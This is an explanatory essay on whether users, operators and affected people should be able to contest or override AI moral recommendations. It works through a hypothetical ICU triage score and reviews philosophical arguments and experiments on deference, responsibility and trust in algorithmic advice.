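# Should users be able to contest and override an AI system's moral recommendations?

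## What does it mean to contest or override a moral recommendation?

A moral recommendation is advice about what someone ought to do. It rests partly on factual claims and partly on a weighting of values, such as how much a patient's better chance of survival should count against a fairer spread of treatment. Chatbots now give such advice to people who ask whether they may break a promise, and public agencies and hospitals use AI systems that suggest which family to investigate or which patient to treat first. Researchers usually use the term "contestability" when they study when people should be able to challenge such output. Most of their work concerns loans, hiring, fines and similar decisions, which depend more on prediction than on moral judgment, so their definitions need some adjustment to fit moral advice.

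### The last intensive-care bed

In a hypothetical case, two patients need intensive care and the hospital has one bed left. A computer system reads both records, scores each patient and recommends one of them. A lower score means a higher priority. The scoring rules come from the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals that run short of beds or ventilators in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Under that policy a team of people calculates the scores, but in this example software does it.

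| Criterion | Points | Patient A, 61, bus driver | Patient B, 38, accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying in hospital | 1 (under 25%), 2 (25–49%), 3 (50–75%), 4 (over 75%) | 55%: 3 | 30%: 2 |
| Likely to die within a year from an end-stage condition | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontline essential worker | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Home in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 2 |

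Patient A gets the bed by one point, though patient B would get it if only the risk of death counted. If they had tied, the younger patient would have come first, and if their ages had also been close, the hospital would have drawn lots. The first two rows are predictions, but deciding how many points each is worth is a moral choice, as is counting a job or an address at all. The drafters reasoned that society owes something to people who take on extra risk of infection, and that poorer patients tend to arrive sicker because of unjust living conditions.

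### Contest, override, appeal

To contest a recommendation or decision is to give reasons for changing it, which requires no authority. If B's brother tells a doctor that the record is out of date, he contests the score. To override a recommendation is to act against it or replace it on one's own authority, with or without giving reasons. If the physician in charge gives B the bed despite the score, she overrides it. An appeal is a formal request, supported by reasons, for someone with the authority to change a decision to review it and correct it if it is wrong. If the brother files a request for a fresh calculation, he appeals.

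*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes parking enforcement in Amsterdam, a real process with much less moral content. Cameras on patrol cars read licence plates, and software checks whether each car has a right to be parked there. If no payment arrives within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photographs for a misread plate or an exceptional circumstance, such as a driver who is unloading. If in doubt, the inspector can send a colleague by scooter. An inspector who drops the case overrides the system. The car's owner can contest the decision only once the fine arrives, and then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs.

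Researchers have defined "contestability" both broadly and narrowly. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, started from the plain sense, the ability to contest decisions, and found little guidance on what it requires. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025), in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, trace the idea to appeals and complaints in legal proceedings and stress that an explanation is not enough for people who have no way to demand a correction. Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", and add that such systems establish a procedural relationship between the people a decision concerns and the people who control the system. Alfrink (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, describes this relationship as a dialogue.

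Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer a narrower definition, in which contestability means giving people information they can use to demand that an unfavourable decision be revoked. The information need only be strong enough to trigger a review. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also focuses on getting a decision reversed.

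The choice of definition matters in the hospital bed example, because someone decided to subtract a point for a poor neighbourhood long before A and B fell ill. Under the broad definition, challenging that choice while the hospital is still setting up the system counts as contesting it. Huang and Grote treat such challenges as questions about whether the system as a whole is justified, and reserve contestability for individual cases. Their definition makes a single patient's claim clearer, but it leaves out too much for moral recommendations, because most of the values enter at the design stage. The Australian Government's voluntary AI principles cover both levels. As *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) summarises them, people should have a timely process to challenge either the use of a system or its output.

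### Who is "the user"?

The word "user" can refer to three kinds of people. One is an advice-seeker, who asks a system about their own conduct. For example, a patient's daughter might ask a chatbot whether it would be selfish to press the hospital for a bed. She can disregard the answer without anyone's permission, but it helps her to be able to contest it by asking for the reasons, objecting, and learning where thoughtful people disagree.

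An operator is a professional who receives a system's recommendation and makes a decision about someone else. In the example, the operator is the triage officer, the physician the hospital puts in charge of allocation. The University of Pittsburgh's policy separates that job from bedside care, so the doctors who treat A and B may object to a score but may not make the triage decision. An operator needs the authority to override, but that authority also needs limits because other people are harmed when an override goes badly.

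A and B are affected persons, meaning the people the decision is about, who often never see the recommendation. A power to override it would not help them, because both would use it and the hospital would still have only one bed. They need to know that a system had a part in the decision, to hear the reasons, and to have someone else review the case.

Huang and Grote point out that a human operator can complicate things for the affected person. When a human has the final say, B's family has to find out how the officer used the recommendation as well as how the system produced it. The officer may have misread a sound score or made up for a faulty one. Huang and Grote set this problem aside and analyse fully automated decisions. The problem is hard to avoid with moral advice, since a recommendation by definition leaves the act to somebody.

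### Why advice can bind without being an order

A triage officer with full authority to depart from the recommendation can still find it hard to do so, because the recommendation is the default. If the screen shows A's name and nobody intervenes, A gets the bed. Departing from the recommendation takes time, and the University of Pittsburgh's policy calls for a first assessment within 90 minutes. Similarly, a parking fine in Amsterdam goes out unless the inspector finds a reason to stop it.

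Departures may also need a justification that compliance does not. Suppose the software asks for a written reason when the officer picks B but not when she picks A. Under the University of Pittsburgh's policy, the triage team reports its decisions, with supporting documents, to hospital leaders every day. If the software flagged departures in such a report, the leaders would know which decisions to ask about. And if the hospital counts each officer's overrides and raises the number at her annual review, the advice comes close to being an instruction, even though the rules haven't changed. The risk of blame also discourages overrides, because an officer who followed the score can point to it if A dies, but has only her own judgment to point to if she overrode it and B dies.

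Some of this friction is useful, since it also stops an officer from giving the bed to a friend. The permitted grounds for an override matter too. The University of Pittsburgh's rules bar triage officers from using principles or beliefs from outside the document, which rules out an override on moral grounds. The *Critical Care Triage Algorithm* (2022), a flowchart for the same kind of decision, calls for adjusting a score that is not clinically consistent, with input from the triage team and attention to possible bias. An officer under both sets of rules could change a score for clinical reasons, but not because they disagreed with the values behind it.

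Operators can also trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with this bias would approve A's score without asking whether the record is up to date. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where the machine does better than people. It would lead an officer to trust her own impression of the two patients over a risk score with a better track record than hers.

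### Four ways of being wrong

Suppose patient A retired last year but his record still lists him as a bus driver. Without the deduction his score is 2, the patients tie, and the bed goes to B, who is younger. A false fact like this is the easiest fault to prove, because a call to the bus company can confirm the error. A missing fact is harder to prove, because somebody has to realise that it matters. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a medical model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the pattern that holds for most vegans doesn't apply to him. The same would be true of patient B if an inherited, harmless condition had raised one of her blood values for years and the system treated it as a sign of organ failure.

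The measuring instrument can also be at fault. Before the pandemic, plans for crisis care relied on the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. The University of Pittsburgh's drafters cite evidence that it predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly and was miscalibrated for Black patients in a way that would have unfairly disadvantaged them. ASPR TRACIE, an information service of the US health department, now describes the score as inappropriate as the primary means of allocating scarce resources. This is also a factual error, but patients could not have found it in their own files because detecting it required studies of many patients.

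Now suppose every fact is right but the software misapplies a rule: it adds a point for a disadvantaged neighbourhood where it should subtract one. A's score rises to 3 and the system recommends B. Anyone who has the table and the two records can show the mistake. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) treat contesting as this kind of check, in which people assess whether a decision and its explanation are permissible under an organisation's governance framework. Such a check catches departures from the framework but does not test the framework itself.

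Unequal treatment of like cases is harder to identify. The policy adds four points when a patient will probably die within a year from an end-stage condition. It leaves this to individual clinical judgment, and the drafters gave no list of conditions because they feared hospitals would apply one as a blanket rule. Suppose the system gives B four points for advanced lung disease, but last week it gave none to a man with the same findings. Unless the two cases differ in some way that matters, at least one of the scores is wrong, but we can't tell which by comparing them. A language model can even treat a single case unequally, if its moral verdict changes with the wording of the question. Discrimination is also unequal treatment of like cases. If the system would have favoured B had she been white, with everything else the same, it has counted race when it should not have. In less clear examples,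 people can disagree about which cases are alike. Whether a man of 61 and a woman of 38 have equal claims to a bed is a moral question, and the policy settles it only for ties.

Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine, has raised the question of what grounds anyone has to contest a decision if the algorithm followed the process its makers programmed. B's brother faces this question once he has checked every fact and sum. He objects that a job and an address have outweighed a difference of 25 percentage points in the risk of death. He and the drafters both have reasons for their weightings, and they may disagree without either side having made a mistake.

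The university's own drafts show that the weighting is not settled. The University of Pittsburgh (2020) version rested mainly on saving lives and saving life-years. A year later the drafters had dropped long-term life expectancy to avoid disadvantaging people with life-shortening disabilities, so a patient with three years to live ranks equally with one who has thirty. The 2021 policy also lets each hospital choose between ranking patients by raw score and sorting them into three priority groups, and calls both approaches reasonable. Scores from 1 to 3 all fall into the top group. Recalculating the scores cannot settle whether a hospital should rank by raw score, which gives the bed to A, or use the groups, which on a natural reading would treat A and B as tied and give the bed to B because she is younger.

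Evidence can still bear on part of a disagreement over values. The drafters defend the deduction for essential workers partly by predicting that it will reduce racial disparities in deaths, and if that prediction failed, they would lose one argument for it. But B's family, with only an evening, cannot wait the months it would take to collect the data. For a first allocation, the University of Pittsburgh's policy therefore admits only appeals that claim an error, either that the team miscalculated the score or that it misused a tiebreaker. The grounds are wider when a hospital proposes to take a bed or ventilator away from a patient who already has it, but even then the policy rejects objections to the framework itself.

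### Aijaz's five grounds

Aisha Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes a list of grounds for moral systems in particular. By an artificial moral agent she means an AI system that claims to make moral decisions, or at least ethically informed ones. A challenger may contest it on any of five grounds:

- Ethical: the decision has bad consequences, breaches a duty or a right, or violates an ethical principle.
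- Epistemological: the system relied on inaccurate, missing or superfluous information, or on biased data.
- Explainable: the system cannot show what led to its decision.
- Empirical: the information was right, but the decision had unintended results in practice, or the system departed from its function.
- Evaluative: people cannot give the system feedback, intervene in its work or override it.

In one of her illustrations, which is close to the bed example, a system that allocates vaccines, treatments or donor organs must choose between a pregnant woman and a renowned scientist. The person not chosen could object that the choice was unjust, that nobody could explain it to the family or the doctors, that it led to an avoidable death even though the medical history was correct, or that the hospital had left the decision entirely to a machine.

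The explainable and evaluative grounds add to the four faults above because they do not depend on a wrong answer. A system could pick the right patient every time and still fail on both. The ethical ground is less tidy because it covers both a breach of an accepted standard, which a challenger can often prove, and a bad balance of consequences, which may depend on how someone weighs them. Unequal treatment has no heading of its own and would have to go under ethics or biased data.

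The framework is conceptual. Aijaz developed it by asking questions, talking with experts and drawing conclusions, and she reports no trial in which people used it to challenge a working system. Challengers can chart how urgent a case is, but they choose the numbers themselves without a fixed standard, so two people could rate the same case quite differently. She grants that some cases have no clear ethical answer, and that medicine and war do not always allow an immediate challenge.

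Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important and holds that human decisions must take precedence over the machine's, partly because ethics is so subjective. Subjectivity alone does not justify that precedence, because people also wrote the point table, after consulting citizens, ethicists and experts in disaster medicine. A triage officer who overrides the table on moral grounds replaces their weighting with her own, which she made alone and in a hurry.

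## Should a person have the last word even if the machine is right more often?

Philosophers have offered better reasons for putting human decisions first than the subjectivity of ethics, which is a poor one. Several of these reasons would hold even if a machine gave better moral advice than most people. A hospital can check a forecast of death by waiting to see who dies, but it can't check that way whether a bus driver's job deserves a point in triage. One workable test is to compare quick verdicts with slow ones. A system would be right more often than a tired triage officer if its recommendations more often matched what she, or a panel of thoughtful people, would conclude after weeks of reflection. Suppose a system passes that test.

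### Acting for the right reasons

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because a trusted source holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Many philosophers find this odd even where the source is reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines someone who wonders whether he may eat meat. He can trust a friend on whether animals suffer, and he can ask for her moral opinion and weigh it. If he simply believes her when she says that eating animals is wrong, he seems to have skipped something he should have done himself. Applied to a machine, the argument runs as follows:

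1. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Someone who follows a recommendation only because of its source does not act for those reasons.
3. So a person who wants to act well should form her own moral judgments and treat the machine as an adviser at most.

The first premise comes from Kant, who compared two shopkeepers. Both give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he has not responded to the reasons for honesty. That takes what Hills calls moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why a promise binds can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, reason from the facts to the conclusion, and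 do the same in a similar case. People acquire these abilities by practice, as they learn to swim, and can't get them from a bare verdict.

Hills limits this conclusion, since full understanding is an ideal and people who fall short of it sometimes do better to follow someone else. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist and he can't see why, he should believe them. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) goes further. It grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, and that relying on it is therefore less than ideal, but argues that this is no reason to disregard a reliable source. Ignoring good advice doesn't produce understanding either, and a person can act on the advice now and work out the reasons later.

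The argument has force when someone is seeking advice. A daughter who asks a chatbot whether it would be selfish to press the hospital for a bed has her own character at stake. But she needs reasons she can test and argue with, and being free to ignore the answer doesn't give her any.

The triage officer is in a different position because, if she judges for herself and picks the wrong patient, someone else dies, and the moral worth of her reasoning does not help that patient. Understanding still helps her notice cases that the drafters of the rules never imagined. Patients A and B are not the ones acting, so the argument supports only their interest in having someone who can explain the decision, not a say in it.

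### Gambling with other people

David Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, defends deference by treating moral error as a risk:

1. Other things being equal, a person must minimise the risk of doing wrong.
2. If a source is more reliable than she is, deferring to it lowers that risk.
3. So, unless something else counts against it, she ought to defer.

In Enoch's main example, he tends to think a war is justified when it breaks out, then feels ashamed of that view a few weeks later. His colleague Alon condemns each war from the start. When another war begins and seems justified to Enoch, he has the deciding vote on funding it, and he concludes that he should vote as Alon would. His evidence that Alon is reliable is that he later came to agree with Alon about the earlier wars. This is the kind of evidence described above, which compares quick judgments with slower ones, and it exists only because Enoch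 kept forming his own judgments. A hospital that stopped its staff from forming theirs would lose one way to check whether its system was still reliable.

Suppose the system picks the right patient in 90 cases out of 100, the officer does so in 80, and their mistakes are independent. If each case involves only two patients, either the system or the officer must be right whenever they disagree. They will disagree in about 26 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. An officer who always followed her own view would therefore make eight corrective overrides, which replace a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and 18 harmful ones, which replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision.

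Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the first premise. He denies that moral recklessness is a wrong at all, and argues that people who set out to avoid it would need an unpleasant motive, which the philosopher Michael Smith calls "moral fetishism". Roughly, they would care more about being in the right than about the people affected. Even if Weatherson is right, his view does little to excuse an officer who wrongly denies a patient the bed, because she has still wronged that patient. Enoch also attributes the oddness of deference to emotion. Moral feelings normally respond to a particular cruelty or kindness, and a verdict taken on trust gives them little to respond to. He thinks this explains the unease without weakening the duty to defer.

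A more practical reply concerns how to defer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), which deals with expert domains in general, argues that a person should treat an accurate system's output as one reason among others. On a rival view, the verdict of an authority she recognises replaces her own reasons. Under the paper's rule, the officer would start each of the 26 disagreements with odds of 18 to 8 against herself, and would override the system only if she had evidence strong enough to reverse those odds, such as a call to the bus company confirming that A has retired. Whether professionals can identify such cases is an empirical question.

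Enoch's argument is strongest for operators, because other people bear the risk of their mistakes. It also applies to advice-seekers when their decisions affect others. If someone asks a chatbot whether to break a promise to a friend, a bad decision risks the friend's interests as well as their own. A and B each have a reason to want the more reliable decision-maker, whether human or machine. They also have a reason to want an appeal if the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

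### Deciding about one's own life

An advice-seeker can answer Enoch more easily when the risk is mostly his own:

1. Competent adults may direct their own lives, even where someone else would direct them better.
2. Choosing which values to live by is part of directing a life.
3. So a person may set aside a moral recommendation about his own life, even a good one.

The obvious reply is to build a machine that starts from the person's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose such software in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. The user states her moral criteria, or the software asks what she would think right in various situations and works out rules from her answers. The software then gathers the facts and ranks the options by how closely they meet her criteria. A diner who cares about animals might receive a list of restaurants that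 avoid intensively farmed meat. A strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility, while a religious user's might give it less weight.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial advisor on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the advisor tells a user what she ought to do given her own principles, such as which restaurant to choose. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects autonomy and even enhances it, because people often fail by their own standards for lack of time, information or attention. If they are right, autonomy gives a user little reason to override the advice, since rejecting it would usually mean departing from her own principles.

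Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that the proposal assumes a stable set of values that people don't have. People judge the same harm differently depending on how it is described, for example as an act or an omission. Their values also change with experience, sometimes abruptly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. On the paper's account, a user could never enter her true values free of all such influences. Liu and colleagues don't regard this variation as merely a defect, because it helps people respond to new situations. A user who followed the advisor would be obeying what they call a "transient and noisy snapshot" of her values.

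A user's moral judgments can change over time, which is a serious problem for software that she configures only once. It is less serious for a chatbot that she can correct in mid-conversation, although somebody must still decide whether her earlier or later judgment counts as hers. That difficulty strengthens the case for giving her the last word. When she rejects advice derived from her own stated values, she may be weak-willed or have changed her mind, and she is usually better placed than the software to tell which. But she can also misuse the power to override. Liu and colleagues expect people to accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest, so that the software ends up reinforcing what they already believed.

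None of this carries over easily to operators. A triage officer assigning an intensive-care bed is not deciding about her own life, and software tuned to her personal values would impose them on two strangers. Her conscience may give her grounds to let a colleague decide, but not to reassign the bed. Liu and colleagues consider a version for clinicians based on four principles of medical ethics that the profession already shares (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice). They see problems even with this version, and point to IBM's Watson, whose cancer recommendations maximised disease-free survival and took no account of what individual patients valued.

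Autonomy gives an affected person the last word on some questions but has no bearing on others. Patient B may refuse a ventilator whatever her score, but her authority over her own body gives her no claim to a bed that A also needs.

### Who answers for the decision

Operators have a stronger claim to the last word on grounds of responsibility:

1. Somebody should be answerable for a decision that can cost a life.
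2. A machine cannot be answerable, because it is not a moral agent.
3. A person can be answerable only if she helped to cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough.
4. So a person needs the power to decide otherwise and the information to use it.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, call the two requirements in the third premise the causal condition and the epistemic condition. They tested how decision support affects people's sense of responsibility by showing 274 participants ten 40-second videos each from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe.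 In the first nine videos it always left the correct action selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

| Selectable actions | Felt responsibility | Accuracy in the first nine flights |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lower than in every other group | Higher than in every other group |
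| Two, four or six | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |

People with a single option also decided faster and felt less causally connected to the crash and less knowledgeable about it. They could still reject the recommendation, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which give an operator something to click but no way to prevent harm. Their results are also awkward for defenders of human oversight, because the AI's help improved people's accuracy only when it gave them a single option.

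The responsibility that the single-option group disclaimed did not clearly shift to anyone else. All groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly. The findings on the system's own responsibility are less clear. Faas and colleagues report no change in their abstract, but their detailed results include a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

The ratings measure how responsible people felt, which may not match how responsible they were. No available action could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet people with several options felt more responsible than people with one. They had also made more mistakes on earlier flights and may have had those crashes in mind, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having chosen badly. The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and each of the first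 nine flights had a correct answer, whereas no outcome like a safe landing can settle a disagreement about how much an address should count.

If the appearance of choice is enough to make people accept blame, an institution can exploit it. The researcher M. C. Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, and an operator can absorb the blame for an automated system that she barely controls. The argument against overrides then runs:

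1. Blame tends to fall on whoever formally had the final say.
2. Time pressure, missing information and fear of criticism can make an override unusable in practice.
3. So a nominal power to override can leave the machine in control and the operator at fault.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka (2026) quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, that human supervisors may be reluctant to intervene and that developers and organisations can make scapegoats of them. Susienka doubts that people who can override an AI system would do so often, because the incentives needed to encourage them would probably reduce the time and money the system was supposed to save.

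The objection is strong against empty overrides and much weaker against real ones. An officer can fairly answer for her decision if she has the patient's record, enough time to read it and no penalty for reasonably departing from the system's recommendation. If the hospital can't give her those things, it should answer for the system's decisions itself rather than put her name on them.

People who seek advice can already decide against it, and they are responsible for what they decide. Liu and colleagues borrow Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he has already partly chosen the answer, because he knows roughly what a priest will advise. The same is true of someone who picks a chatbot because it tends to agree with him. Having a responsible officer gives A and B someone to hold to account, but they gain little if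 the hospital blames her and leaves the faulty score in place for the next patient.

### Being heard and being treated alike

Susienka's own argument concerns what institutions owe to the people they decide about, and she intends it to hold even when the machine reaches the same conclusions as human experts:

1. Everyone has a claim to respect simply as a human moral agent, which Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect.
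2. When a doctor or judge makes a life-changing decision, that respect requires a person who takes in what it means for this individual and endorses it as her own.
3. A machine cannot do this, and someone who merely reports its output does not do it either.
4. So, in at least some high-stakes cases, the affected person has a right to a human decision.

That point also readily supports giving people a hearing, since an official can hardly understand what a decision means for someone who has had no chance to speak. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, also argues for reserving certain decisions for humans. She assumes that artificial moral agents lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that they feel nothing, and argues that this matters for relationships and responsibility.

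But recognition may lead to more deaths. Patient B would probably rather have the bed than a sympathetic hearing, and if human decisions are worse on average, somebody dies so that a person can decide. Susienka partly resists the comparison by claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This is too strong, because a doctor's prognosis also depends on how similar patients have fared.

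A more modest version of her argument holds. An officer can listen to B's brother, consider what he says, and still give the bed to A because the score is sound. Recognition requires a person who could have changed the result and who takes responsibility for letting it stand. That is easier to arrange for a prison sentence or a refusal of treatment, two of Susienka's examples, than for a triage decision due within 90 minutes. Having such a person is mainly a right of the people affected and a duty for operators. Someone seeking advice gains little from it, because nobody else is deciding about him.

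A and B also have a claim to equal treatment, which can pull against the right to a hearing:

1. Like cases deserve like treatment.
2. A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same inputs, while officers differ in their judgments and their biases.
3. So case-by-case overrides can make a patient's chances depend on who is on duty, or on whose family argues best.

Susienka replies that a court in which a machine sentenced everybody would treat all defendants the same but recognise none of them. A patient who lost the bed because her brother was less eloquent could fairly say that this answers a different complaint. A more direct reply is that a uniform rule can itself treat people unequally. Susienka's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It wrongly rated Black people as high risk more often than others. The program's owner disputes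 much of the criticism, and the dispute is largely about which definition of fairness to apply. Relying on human discretion doesn't avoid the problem, since Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that racist intuitions distort the judgments even of committed egalitarians.

Equal treatment matters less to someone seeking advice for himself, because he doesn't owe strangers the same choices he makes for himself, though an impartial adviser can help him notice when he is favouring his own side. For an operator, equal treatment makes it important to distinguish overrides that correct a record from overrides that reject a rule. If the officer gives B the bed because A's record wrongly lists him as a working bus driver, she can make the same correction for anyone whose record is out of date. If she does it because she thinks patients should never lose points for their address, her objection applies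 to every patient the table has ranked. Acting on it only for B would favour B over everyone else who lost a bed by one point.

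## Does the power to override make people trust the advice?

Equal treatment is a reason to limit overrides, but an institution may have a practical reason to allow them, because people may refuse to use a system they can't correct. If so, a hospital could get its triage officers to use a sound scoring system by letting them occasionally override it. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on forecasts, and the answer depends on how they define trust.

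### Stated, behavioural and warranted trust

An officer who says in a survey that she trusts the system is expressing stated trust. If she gives the bed to the patient the system recommends, she shows behavioural trust, which researchers usually call reliance. She may distrust a recommendation but follow it because she fears blame, or praise it and then ignore it. Either kind of trust is warranted only if the system is reliable enough compared with the other ways she could decide.

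Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, treat trust as a person's belief that an agent will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is her behaviour in engaging with the system or disengaging from it. A person can rely on a lawn sprinkler without trusting it as she would trust a neighbour. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* distinguishes AI that is trustworthy from AI that people merely trust.

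### Adjusting a forecast

The main evidence that control increases use comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016; printed in *Management Science* in 2018). The same researchers had reported in 2015 that most people would use a statistical model when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, people were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had watched the model do better. The 2016 experiments tested whether letting people adjust the model would reduce this aversion.

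Participants predicted the percentile ranks of real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. A model built on data from thousands of students used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether to use the model or rely only on their own forecasts for 20 students, and they earned a larger bonus for more accurate forecasts. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

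| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| First: 288 people in a university laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| | Any amount, for 10 of the 20 students | 73% |
| Second: 816 people online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

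The first experiment also had a group that made no such choice, but saw every forecast and could use it as they liked. In both experiments, people with some power to adjust the forecasts made smaller errors on average than people with none, because more of them used the model.

The adjustments themselves did not improve the forecasts. In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts, and the researchers assigned the method for the first round. People who had to accept the model's forecasts made smaller errors than people who could change them freely, and did about as well as people who could change them by up to 10 percentiles. After learning how they had done, participants chose their own method for the second round. Those who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the unchanged model, 20.3 for those who adjusted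 freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. These averages partly reflect who chose which method, but people randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than people offered free adjustment.

An employer who could require everyone to use the model would therefore have lost little or no accuracy by doing so. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the forecasts worse, but suggest accepting this to get people to use a better forecaster. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* likewise presents the experiment as showing one possible way to get people to accept algorithms that produce better or safer outcomes.

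The researchers replicated their main result with a different forecasting task. In another experiment, with about 2,000 people, they offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. People seem to want some control over any source they know to be fallible, human or machine.

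It is unclear how far this applies to a triage officer. Moving a forecast by two percentiles barely changes it, but a hospital can't divide a bed, so an officer who could change any score by a single point could still move the bed from patient A to patient B. Participants also knew the model's average error, whereas nobody can state an average error for the weight the table gives to a job or an address. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that tight limits on adjustment may not improve accuracy when people know something the system doesn't, as the officer may. They also say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

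### Trust in moral advisers

Tolmeijer and colleagues studied something closer to moral advice. Their 428 participants played drone operators in a simulation, either shooting down a terrorist's drone where it might kill bystanders or delivering gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. In one example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to succeed, but the second saves the most people on average, about 44 compared with 28, so choosing between them depends partly on how much certainty is worth.

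Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, with 30 seconds per decision. Half of each expert's recommendations favoured the surest option and half the highest expected number, and none was clearly bad. The expert only advised some participants, but for others it made the decision and they could veto it.

Whether the expert advised or decided made no significant difference to trust or reliance. But in both arrangements, the expert's choice was the default, participants could switch to another option, and they were told that they were responsible for the outcome. Because everyone could override the expert, the result doesn't show whether that power affects trust or reliance. Testing this would require a third group that had to accept the expert's choice.

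Participants rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15) but rated it lower on moral trust (4.46 against 5.00). Many said that moral descriptions such as "sincere" didn't fit the AI at all. Their behaviour followed their view of its capability. In the first two decisions, about half of them accepted the recommendation, with no significant difference between the AI and the human. In the last two, 61% and 62% accepted the AI's recommendation, against 54% and 57% for the human's. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the absence of obvious mistakes mattered more than the lack of moral trust. The experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was warranted, because the choices had no agreed right answer.

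*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) also found lower moral trust in machines than in humans. This larger project looked at advice alone, in four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first study, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read two dilemmas and an adviser's verdict on each. One dilemma was whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find a group of people in hiding. The other was whether to divert poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one person. Some participants read that the advisers were human experts and others that they were AI systems, but both groups read the same recommendations and reasons.

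Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human ones, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following their advice. The gap in trust remained after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the verdict. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human one. That expectation could lead someone to want the power to override an AI even when its current recommendation looks right.

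Part of the distrust concerned the reasoning. People trusted human and AI advisers less when they recommended sacrificing someone for the greater good, particularly when the death was the means of saving the others. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on a system's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning. An override lets an officer avoid a conclusion she dislikes, but it doesn't make the reasoning behind it more acceptable to her.

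Myers and Everett measured stated trust, and their first study did not vary whether anyone could override the advice. Earlier work by the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018) is more relevant to that question. According to Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass*, they concluded that to make people less averse to machines making moral decisions, it must be very clear both that the machine is expert and that a human can override it. Some aversion remained even then, and 32% of participants opposed using machines even as advisers. So the large effect that control had in forecasting may be much smaller for moral decisions.

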